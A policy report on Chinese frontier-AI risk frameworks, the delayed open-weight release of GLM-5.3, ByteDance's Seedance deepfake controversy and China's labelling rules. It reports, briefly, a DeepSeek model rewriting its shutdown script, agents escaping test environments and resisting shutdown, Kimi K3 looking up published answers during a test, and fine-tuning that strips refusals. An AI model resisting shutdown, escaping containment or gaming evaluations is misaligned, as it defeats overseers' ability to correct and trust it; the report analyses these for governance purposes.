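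No government published a test of GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released the weights, whereas Britain and the US had done so for K3. Testers could have used GLM-5.3 through its API in August, but Z.ai did not make the weight release depend on their findings.

Z.ai set the release date at the outset, before it had finished the assessment, and did not publicly name any result that would have led it to wait longer. The delay was therefore a pause for extra work rather than a decision about whether to publish. DeepSeek's later policy would have required an ethics committee to approve the release, because GLM-5.3 was better at exploitation than any other open model in Z.ai's table, which would put it at least at L2. Its CyberGym score, which was higher than those of the leading closed models, might have put it at L3. Z.ai wrote its own framework for open-weight releases only after this episode.

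A longer delay would also have had limited effect. GLM-5.2 had been public since June, and Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the same base model further. A rival with enough money and expertise could have attempted something similar with the public version. Most criminals could not, because the training required so many environments that Z.ai used agents to build some of them. The timing of the finished weights' release therefore still matters for most criminals.

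The delay also did Z.ai little harm. Customers could pay for the model in the meantime, the warning advertised how powerful it was, and the model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Other developers could therefore do the same without losing much, but the delay is weak evidence of what Z.ai would do if safety required it to give up a release altogether. This will matter more if the company gets closer to superintelligence, which its co-founder Tang Jie has named as its goal.

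## The risk frameworks of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights in August 2026 without following a published policy of its own. Three months later, it helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which explains how a developer should judge whether a model is safe enough for anyone to download. Five of the eight contributors are from Concordia AI and three are from Z.ai. They started from a broader framework that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 and updated to version 2.0 a year later.

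### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

The broader framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Developers test the model during analysis, then decide during evaluation what the results allow them to do. Governance assigns responsibility through bodies such as risk committees and review boards.

The web page for Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four kinds of risk: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks that arise when institutions can't keep up with the technology.

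For the most serious risks, a developer needs to know which outcomes must never happen (red lines) and which scenarios could lead to them (yellow lines). The idea of yellow lines comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), named for the principle that safety should advance as fast as capability. The paper presented yellow lines as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's, so the Chinese framework is partly derived from American ones.

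Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For cyberattacks, the laboratory's testers distinguish between a model that helps a human attacker and one that carries out the whole attack. They describe manipulation as changing people's opinions by hidden or unfair means, often against their interests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the biological red lines from version 1.0: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Even a good search engine lowers these barriers a little, and the wording doesn't specify how much a model must lower them to cross the red line.

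The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely, as long as it keeps monitoring the model. For a yellow-zone model, it must strengthen its safeguards and control how people use it. For a red-zone model, it must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

### The laboratory's tests

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues applied the zones to 18 models and found that none crossed a red line. Eight came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral.

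| Area | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Break into servers to find hidden text; turn a flaw into a working exploit | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Correct laboratory protocols; answer or refuse questions about dangerous substances | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion | Change the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most in the yellow zone |
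| Deception | Stay honest under pressure; not underperform on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Develop AI without secretly pursuing another goal | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copy itself to another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Commit fraud together with other agents | No zone assigned |

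The first cyber test used 40 professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions. Each model controlled a computer with hacking tools and unrestricted internet access, so it could have looked for published solutions, as Kimi K3 later did in another test. That would have inflated its score, so it is somewhat more reassuring that no model crossed the yellow line.

To compare safety with general ability, the testers also gave each model a capability score. On each benchmark, they set the weakest model at 0 and the strongest at 1, and placed the others in between:

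adjusted score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

For instance, if the weakest model got 20% and the strongest 100%, a model with 60% would receive 0.5. The testers then averaged the general and specialist benchmarks separately and weighted the two averages equally. This score ranks models against each other but can't show whether the whole group is dangerous, so the testers needed the red and yellow lines for that.

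Liu and colleagues also found that newer models had gradually become less safe on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. Their results were least conclusive on biological and chemical risks, where they could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. They said that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper tests.

Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, did not resolve this. It covered cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology or chemistry. The lab did make the cyber tests harder, with 17 new attack scenarios, and added a method for repairing flaws automatically.

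Both rounds of tests came before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so the finding that no model had crossed a red line is probably out of date for the best Chinese models. Concordia's own monitor tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In August 2026, Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

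### Why open weights need lower thresholds

For a yellow-zone model, version 2.0 relies on identity checks on users, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where people use the model. A developer can apply these safeguards only while the model is on servers it controls. The open-weight framework is an attempt to manage the same risks without those safeguards. It applies only to open models near the frontier in dangerous areas, not to the many smaller ones.

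Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions. The first three come from the 2025 framework:

- **Deployment environment** is where and under what constraints people use the model, including the monitoring and laws that apply there.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. For an open model, this includes what a well-resourced group could get out of it by training it further.
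- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good network security or screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The model crosses a threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this, but an example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning.

Suppose a company has a model that can break into small business networks. A thousand criminals want to use it, and each would make ten attempts a month. The damage becomes unacceptable above 100 successful break-ins a month.

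If the company keeps the model on its servers, its filters and account checks might stop 95% of these criminals. The remaining 50 make 500 attempts a month, so the damage becomes unacceptable once the model succeeds more than 20% of the time.

If the company publishes the weights, it can't stop any of the criminals from using the model. The cost of hardware might still keep out half of them, but the other 500 would make 5,000 attempts, so the model would cross the threshold at a success rate of 2%. If further training would double the model's success rate, the company should worry about releasing it even at 1%.

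Resilience can raise the limit again. If defenders use the same open model to repair their networks, and society can then absorb 200 break-ins a month, the 2% limit becomes 4%. This is the framework's best argument for openness, because defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems. Tse and colleagues caution that this works only if defences improve faster than open models and reach people before attackers use those models.

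Resilience is also the hardest of the four to judge. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a company that uploads weights releases them to every country at once. A hospital in a country with few security specialists may be far easier to harm than a bank in Shanghai or London. If the company assesses resilience only in well-defended countries, it will set the threshold too high for everyone else.

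They also recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. This is sensible, since a skill harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another. But it gives a company that wants to publish wide discretion to decide that society can cope with the risks.

### Worst-case tests and marginal risk

Most safety tests ask a model questions and record its answers. Someone who has the weights can also train the model on harmful tasks or edit the weights directly, so these tests show only the minimum that person could get it to do. DeepSeek now removes the filter in its own tests, which is a first step. Tse and colleagues say developers also need to try malicious training on their models before releasing the weights.

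They cite OpenAI researchers who, in August 2025, trained open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. Such a test gives a better idea of the worst case but can't rule out a worse one, since attackers may later find better methods and use them on weights they have already downloaded.

The comparison with other models measures marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already get. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much checking a release needs:

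| Compared with the best closed models | Checks before release |
|---|---|
| Better | The most intensive testing and an outside audit, followed by continuous monitoring |
| About equal | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simpler tests and self-governance by developers and the open-source community |

They don't specify how far behind a model must be to count as "well below". CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, so Z.ai could argue that even the most capable open model for hacking needed only light checks. But criminals can't freely use the best closed models, so for many of them the best open model is a more realistic comparison. DeepSeek's December policy handles this better, because it requires a red-line analysis and committee approval even for a model that only matches the strongest open one.

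Judging releases by marginal risk can also mislead when many companies do it in turn, because ten releases may each add a little danger and together add a lot. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but a single company has little reason to count the danger its competitors have added. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that one marginal-risk approach was "based on a moving target" and had no outside oversight. It added that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

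The developer must also repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, training methods, tools or form of release. This requirement would have covered GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by further training GLM-5.2's base model.

### Why filtering data lasts longer than refusals

A model trained to refuse questions about weapons usually keeps the knowledge and learns not to share it. A small amount of further training on only a few harmful examples can undo the refusals. According to research that Tse and colleagues cite, an attacker can even get the model itself to write those examples.

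If the developer filters out dangerous material before training, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge from scratch. Recent studies found that models trained on filtered data resisted malicious training far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks.

"Unlearning", in which a developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, has worked less well. It often hides the knowledge without removing it. Researchers have defeated leading methods by training the model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject.

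Filtering training data has limits too. An attacker can give a trained model a dangerous document, and a capable model may understand it well enough to help. Researchers also don't fully know which training material produces which abilities. Hacking ability is particularly hard to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, but this lowered the model's hacking score only modestly. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, which depend on specialised knowledge that most users never need. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend combining several defences.

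### What happens in the yellow zone

The zones work differently for open-weight models. To be in the green zone, a model must remain acceptably safe even after someone has modified it to stop refusing harmful requests. If a model is in the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones its release. If the developer discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, it has to rely on hosting websites and others to limit the harm.

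In the yellow zone, the developer can release the model in stages, limit downloads to approved users, or offer access through its servers while it considers publishing the weights. These options keep some of the benefits of openness, such as allowing outside researchers to examine the model in detail.

But a staged release may end with the developer publishing the weights, which removes the controls that made the risk tolerable. The model should therefore qualify for the green zone before that last stage, either because its safeguards have become more durable or because society is better prepared. Tse and colleagues do not say this explicitly, so a company could briefly delay a yellow-zone model and then publish its weights with much the same risks as before.

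### The missing analysis of loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release increases it compared with closed release. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They leave out systemic risks for the same reason.

There is a reasonable case for this. A model's tendency to resist shutdown comes from its training, and releasing the weights doesn't change it. Closed models have escaped from test environments too, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internal workings, which may help them find ways to prevent loss of control.

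Concordia has since produced evidence for the opposing view. In its November test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script far more often without the provider's filters than with them. People who download the weights run the model without those filters. One test of one model is not substantial evidence, but Tse and colleagues said this kind of difference would change their minds.

The developer of a closed model can also shut down its servers if the model behaves dangerously, but nobody can do that for thousands of copies of an open model on other people's computers. Openness could therefore make an incident harder to stop even if it doesn't make one more likely, and the framework is supposed to consider both likelihood and severity.

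The lack of evidence also offers limited reassurance. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't see how people use downloaded models and that methods for monitoring them are underdeveloped. A developer might never learn of an agent that evaded its operator on a private server. Concordia's newsletter had warned in May 2026 that loss-of-control safety was stagnating while safeguards against misuse improved.

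Despite the omission, the framework keeps the loss-of-control red lines from version 2.0, and a model that crosses one belongs in the red zone. Developers therefore have to stop at these lines, but the framework gives them little guidance on how open weights might bring a model closer to one.

### Z.ai's release as an example of good practice

Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of choosing how to release a model. In their account, security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

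Z.ai employees helped to write this, and its only source is Z.ai's post on X of 14 August, the day the company announced the delay and at least eleven days before the weights came out. The post is good evidence of what Z.ai planned, but it can't show that the company finished the evaluations or what the results were.

The release also falls short of the framework's advice. Z.ai published no results from worst-case tests, and outside researchers later removed nearly all of the model's refusals by altering the weights. Testing the model with malicious training before release would probably have revealed this weakness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, was only a few months behind the best closed models in capability but far behind them on safety.

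Tse and colleagues had few Chinese examples to choose from, since Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier delay of this kind. GLM-5.3 does show that a company can give partners access before the public. It would have been a more useful case study if Tse and colleagues had also discussed what went wrong, especially since Wagner commented on their draft.

### How American company frameworks differ

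The main difference is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other American developers say in their frameworks what they will do with their own models, while Tse and colleagues make recommendations to developers in general. Z.ai never promises to follow those recommendations.

METR compared nine American companies' frameworks in December 2025. Eight set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and seven described conditions under which they would halt deployment. OpenAI, for example, won't deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Applying this threshold still takes judgement, but it specifies whom the model must help and what to compare it with, while the biological red line that Zhang and colleagues quote specifies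 neither.

All nine American companies also promised to protect their weights from theft, but that promise is pointless once a company publishes its weights. The Chinese framework is more useful here because it addresses a danger that most American frameworks try to avoid by keeping the weights secret.

Among American companies, METR found that xAI covered loss of control and Google DeepMind covered misalignment, a closely related risk, while Meta covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) covers "concerning propensities", such as a tendency to deceive users. Some American developers are paying more attention to a subject that the Chinese open-weight framework mostly sets aside.

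Tse and colleagues explain their omission, unlike one company whose policy was graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That paper gave the company 0% on this point because it had left out risks such as manipulation or loss of control without justification.

A company can publish a risk framework and still do poorly on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety, gave xAI a failing grade although the company had published a framework. Mistral also failed, as did DeepSeek, which did not yet have its December policy. The institute called inadequate safety a global problem, not a regional one.

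Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a risk framework and comply with it. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. No Chinese law requires developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk.

### Who signed in Seoul

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments, in which developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to withhold models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies joined on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified them as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

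According to METR's list, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks by December 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) likewise listed frameworks for five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Z.ai has since come closest of the three to keeping its Seoul promise, but co-writing the open-weight framework doesn't fulfil it. A signatory has to explain how it will assess its own models and when it might not deploy them, while the framework describes how developers in general should do this. Z.ai could close most of the gap by announcing that it will apply the framework to its next release and publish the results.

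DeepSeek has gone further than any other Chinese company in binding itself, although it did not sign the Seoul commitments. Its policy of December 2026 sets conditions for its releases and specifies who must approve them, but DeepSeek can presumably change these rules. Moonshot's October rule is narrower, since it covers only hacking.

### Fitting company policies into China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, suggest a way to make such policies compulsory, starting from China's existing system for dealing with disasters. In February 2025, the government listed AI security incidents in its National Emergency Response Plan, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

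China's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. TC260 has already applied these phases to generative AI services. Its September 2025 guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but they cover many ordinary problems as well as grave ones.

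Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add catastrophic risk, which they define as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. For prevention, each frontier developer would have to state in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, which results would count as dangerous and how it would respond. For monitoring, it would run the tests at set intervals and treat a bad result as an early warning. Zhang and colleagues compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes.

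The proposal's main strength is that officials could use an existing system. Chinese regulators already require assessments before public services launch and have set numerical standards for those assessments. They could add a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons to this process, which companies already know. The yellow line also fits the process well because it was designed as an early warning.

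Regulators would still need people who can judge the results. The Shanghai laboratory has the expertise, but it trains its own models, and its biological tests were inconclusive in 2025. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's current rules mainly target content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

Open weights make the later phases much harder. If a hosted model helps someone attack a power grid, the authorities can order the company to switch the model off. With an open model, they would have to find whoever is running the copy, possibly in another country. Rules that require prompt reporting, such as California's 24-hour limit for incidents that threaten lives, also help less, because the developer may learn of the attack from the news. Regulators would have to see the test results for open models before the company uploads the weights.

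## Whether image, video and voice models pose separate risks

The Chinese risk frameworks group dangers by the harm a model could do and have no separate category for image, video or voice models. But in February 2026, ByteDance restricted a video model within three days of letting people try it.

A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Some multimodal models generate a picture, a voice or a clip from a user's description. Others take in a photograph, a video or a screenshot, then answer a question about it or act on it. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes a model of this second kind, which can read a screen and operate software that has no API. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2B-SFT*, which anyone can download, also operates programs from images of the screen.

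Models that generate media overlap with models that reason and act. A video generator has to interpret a user's clips before it can imitate them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an image generator that can reason and search the web before it draws. But a generated video is dangerous when people believe it, while a model that operates a computer can do damage without deceiving anyone.

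### Seedance 2.0 and the voice from a photograph

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 makes video clips of 4 to 15 seconds with matching sound. According to its technical paper, *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), users can supply up to nine images, three videos and three sound clips, and the model copies the people, movements or voices in them. ByteDance opened a test version on its Jimeng app on 7 February.

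Two days later Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology channel MediaStorm, showed what Seedance 2.0 had generated from a photograph of his face. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reported that the model produced a voice almost identical to Pan's, although he had not given it a recording. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reported that it also recreated his office and showed him from behind. Pan called the results "terrifying".

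A photograph contains little information about a voice. In ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026), Pan concluded that ByteDance had trained Seedance extensively on his company's videos. If so, the model probably matched a face from its training data to a voice it had learned there. People with hours of video online would then be most at risk, because a photograph of someone not in the training data would yield only a plausible voice. To imitate that person, a fraudster would also need a recording, which Seedance accepts as an input.

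On the Monday evening, a ByteDance employee told a chat group of creators that the model no longer supported real people as its main reference material, writing that "the boundary of creativity is respect." ByteDance had blocked the photographs but did not say it had removed the model's ability to generate a voice from a photo, though TechNode described the change as suspending that feature. Jimeng and ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, also began asking users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital double. By the official launch on 12 February, users needed identity verification or legal authorisation to use a real person's portrait, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026).

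ByteDance gave little explanation for stopping uploads of human photos for Seedance 2.0. Jimeng's operators cited user feedback and "a healthy and sustainable creative environment". Trivium China thought the move looked like an attempt to head off risk before anyone forced the company to act (*ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0*, 2026). The concern about possible scams and fake news in TechNode's coverage was the reporter's own.

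Copyright soon became the main issue. Disney, Netflix and three other studios sent ByteDance legal demands within days, and Hollywood groups also complained that Seedance used actors' likenesses without permission, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates*. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards. The studios' trade association wanted "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

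On 15 February, Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, said that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic faces and protected characters. The source for his statement is a timeline, labelled by Caixin as AI-generated, in Caixin Global's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). In March, ByteDance shelved the worldwide launch while its engineers worked to prevent further copyright violations, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026).

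The pause was short. By 25 March ByteDance was expanding the model to more countries through CapCut, its video-editing app, and the model reached the United States on 7 April. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists the safeguards for this release. CapCut stopped users from making videos from images or footage containing real faces, and tried to block protected characters. It added visible labels, a record of origin inside the file and an invisible watermark meant to identify a clip even after editing. An outside company helped to attack the model in tests, but CapCut does not name the company or give the results.

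The release was staged by country, limited at first to paying customers, and made with more precautions than Moonshot took with Kimi K3. The studios could point to their own characters on screen and threaten to sue, while nobody has a comparable claim over a biological weapon that a model might someday help to build.

These statements from ByteDance and its apps covered likeness, identity and copyright. CapCut's ban on "harmful misinformation" came closest to addressing deception. None of the statements mentioned fraud or catastrophic risk.

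The technical paper has one short paragraph on safety, which says that ByteDance assessed and reduced "potential risks" without naming them. It gives far more detail about quality. Evaluators tried to tell Seedance's clips from real footage, and ByteDance used what it learned to improve how the clips looked. ByteDance also scored how closely the model matched a person in the user's material. Seedance scored 3.35 out of 5 when it worked from a video of the person, but 2.37 when it had to combine a photograph with a sound clip. The same scores would matter to someone using the model for impersonation, so ByteDance had measured much of what it would need to judge the risk of deception, but it presented the results only as evidence of a good product.

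### The rules on deepfakes and labels

Chinese law covers synthetic media in more detail than dangerous capabilities. In 2022, the CAC and two ministries issued the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes.

Under the provisions, a company must verify its users' identities, review their inputs and the system's outputs, and keep records. If it offers a tool for editing faces or voices, it must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. It must also conspicuously label material that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face.

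ByteDance's restrictions in February resemble these duties, so they were not purely voluntary. They also went further in one respect by making Jimeng users show that the face was their own, whereas the provisions only require a company to prompt its users about consent.

The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, define two kinds of label. An explicit label is one a person can see or hear, such as a caption on a video or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is data inside the file that identifies the content as synthetic and names the service that made it. Platforms where people post the material must check for both.

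| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the file | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the uploader declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

The measures also forbid maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels, or supplying tools for doing so. But if a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the service may provide one after explaining that the user is then responsible for labelling. The service must keep a record for at least six months.

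In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), outside experts said that China's binding rules on labels and incident reports gave its companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures. The CAC has also apparently begun to punish violations. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an unsigned news digest, lists a notice from the regulator and a TechNode report of penalties for AI platforms that had failed to label content, both dated 29 April.

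### Labels after a model's weights are public

All of this depends on companies running their models as a service. When ByteDance decided that Seedance should refuse photographs of real people, it could change its own servers the same day. Seedance's weights are not public, but if ByteDance had published them before that decision, every downloaded copy would have kept accepting the photographs.

Labels have the same weakness. A provider usually adds the watermark or metadata as the model generates output, so someone who runs the model at home can skip that step. A developer could instead try to train the model to mark everything it makes, but Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove this mark by training the model further, editing its weights or changing how it runs. They conclude that open release makes reliable labelling impossible to enforce and makes it harder to trace a fake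 to whoever made it.

As a fallback under the law, shown in the table's last row, a platform can check an unlabelled file for traces of AI. This works only if the platform's detector keeps up with the generators, and the best generators leave the fewest traces. The CAC also cannot require foreign platforms to make this check.

Alibaba has published the weights of earlier versions of its Wan video model, and Tencent those of HunyuanVideo, so a forger can already choose a model that has no label, even if closed models make better films. By July ByteDance had a stronger generator, which makes 30-second clips and accepts up to 30 images, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Its filters seem to have improved too. PlayGround.ru, a Russian games site, reported a study in which the new version blocked attempts to use Hollywood's intellectual property (*Seedance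 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*). Open models will probably reach similar quality, without filters that their developers can enforce.

### Deception and impersonation

Several prominent people in China think that generated media is dangerous in its own right. Feng Ji, who produced the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called ByteDance's Seedance the strongest video model on Earth and warned that "hyper-realistic fake videos will become extremely easy to produce". He told people to teach their families and friends to check where a video came from, ECNS reported. Sha Lei, a professor at Beihang University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, defended ByteDance's limits as necessary to guard against misuse.

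There is a good case that image, video and voice models pose separate risks. A scammer can use a cloned voice to steal someone's savings even if the voice model can't write code. Tests for hacking or biology capabilities would not detect this risk, so a developer that ran only those tests would miss the main way its voice or video model could hurt people.

Neither Feng nor Sha argued that fake videos could kill large numbers of people. To do that, a fake would probably have to make a powerful person act before anyone checked it, or change the behaviour of a whole population. The Chinese frameworks have a red line for large-scale manipulation, and Tse and colleagues connect it directly to open models, because unlabelled fakes make manipulation campaigns cheaper and extend their reach. But the Shanghai laboratory tested persuasion through conversation, so its results don't measure how close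 a video generator comes to that line.

### Reasoning and code in any medium

A different view is that catastrophic risk depends on how well a model can reason, write code and carry out long tasks, whatever medium it works in. No leading Chinese developer seems to have argued this explicitly. Z.ai and Concordia come closest in their joint framework, where none of the red lines depends on whether a model can process or generate images. The risk areas in DeepSeek's December policy don't depend on this either.

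GLM-5.3 is good evidence for this view. It works only with text, yet Z.ai delayed releasing its weights because it was so good at turning software flaws into attacks. This makes sense because programs, commands and most descriptions of software flaws are text. Seedance, by contrast, produces impressive pictures and sound but has no reported ability to break into computer systems.

GLM-5.3 shows only that a model can be dangerous without image input. To learn whether image input adds to the danger, testers would need to give the same model the same tasks with and without images. No Chinese developer appears to have published such a comparison for dangerous tasks.

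Visual skills seem to help with some ordinary programming. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* attributes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5's strength at building websites to its combination of coding and visual skills. A model that can look at the page it has built can notice when a button is in the wrong place. Visual skills would less obviously help a hacker, who usually needs to know what a program does rather than what it looks like.

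### Screens, robots and physical harm

Perception may matter more for what a model can access. If an agent can use only the connections its operator has set up, the operator can limit it by removing some. An agent that reads the screen and uses the mouse can work with almost any program a person can. It can also read instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page, and may follow them.

Chinese models are good at finding items on a screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this skill on the crowded screens of professional software. ByteDance's Seed1.8 scored 64.3%, or 73.1% when it could zoom in on part of the image. The higher score is slightly above the 72.7% that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance also trained Seed1.8 to watch a continuous video and decide when to step in, an ability the company calls vital for real-world applications. Moonshot, by contrast, listed "excessive proactiveness"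 among the limitations of Kimi K3.

Hardware costs offer little protection here, because UI-TARS-2B has only about two billion parameters and can run on an ordinary computer, whereas K3 needs dozens of specialised chips. UI-TARS-2B is also far less capable than K3, so it could click through a fraudulent form more easily than it could plan an attack.

TC260 gives the clearest Chinese statement of the link between such systems and physical harm. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that version 3.0 of TC260's governance framework discusses how risk moves from the digital world into the physical one as agents and embodied systems, such as robots, spread. It adds that when agents can use networks, programs and files, weak monitoring or isolation can lead to real actions outside the intended limits. On this account, the danger comes from access as much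 as from perception, and a robot needs both to do much.

The question matters more in China because many people there expect advanced AI to have a body. *Mandate of AI* (2026), an essay about visits to Chinese laboratories and robot makers, contrasts Silicon Valley's idea of software that improves itself with a Chinese idea of intelligence that must deal with the physical world. In 2023 the industry ministry predicted that humanoid robots could be the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric cars. Robot makers told the visitors that they wanted to relieve labour shortages, while Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot company Unitree, said he builds humanoids because they make money.

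Embodied systems still pose risks, although they can seem less frightening than self-improving software because they are tools with jobs in factories or hospitals. Unitree's G1 robot weighs about 35 kilograms, so a single mistake could injure someone but could hardly cause a catastrophe. If thousands of robots used the same model, though, they could all make the same mistake. Tse and colleagues warn of this kind of shared failure in products built on one open model. For now the danger is limited because, as the essay found, humanoids' practical uses are still narrow.

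Loss of control would also be harder to handle if the system could move. But text-based agents have already resisted being switched off in tests, so perception and a body would make the consequences worse without causing the loss of control. The strongest form of the third view is therefore compatible with the second. Reasoning and agency create most of the catastrophic risk, and perception widens the range of harm that could result.

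### What developers publish with multimodal models

Developers have said little about whether image, video and voice models pose separate risks. ByteDance's Seed1.8 card groups its evaluations into language, vision and acting as an agent. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) covers 50 image benchmarks and 24 video benchmarks, and reports that the models trail Claude in coding and Gemini in specialised knowledge. ByteDance tests spatial understanding partly because robots need it. The framework that ByteDance says guides its work on complex tasks covers science, coding, learning from context and real-world jobs, but not safety.

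Less evidence is available for Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, which also release multimodal models. SemiAnalysis looked for safety results from all four companies, but The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives no separate figures for image, video or voice models. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, so the general assurances in the Seedance paper would not count.

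Developers may just be following the rules they face. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of legal compliance, and the law requires labels and content checks. OpenAI published a separate system card for its image generator in April 2026, the same month that ByteDance's paper on Seedance came out. In that paper, ByteDance reports that Seedance scored 3.75 out of 5 for the sound of its Chinese opera, but doesn't say in the paragraph on safety how often the filters let a stranger's face through.

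## How much safety testing Chinese developers publish

ByteDance is typical in saying little about how it tests its models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that China's nine main developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported in October that the firm found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%).

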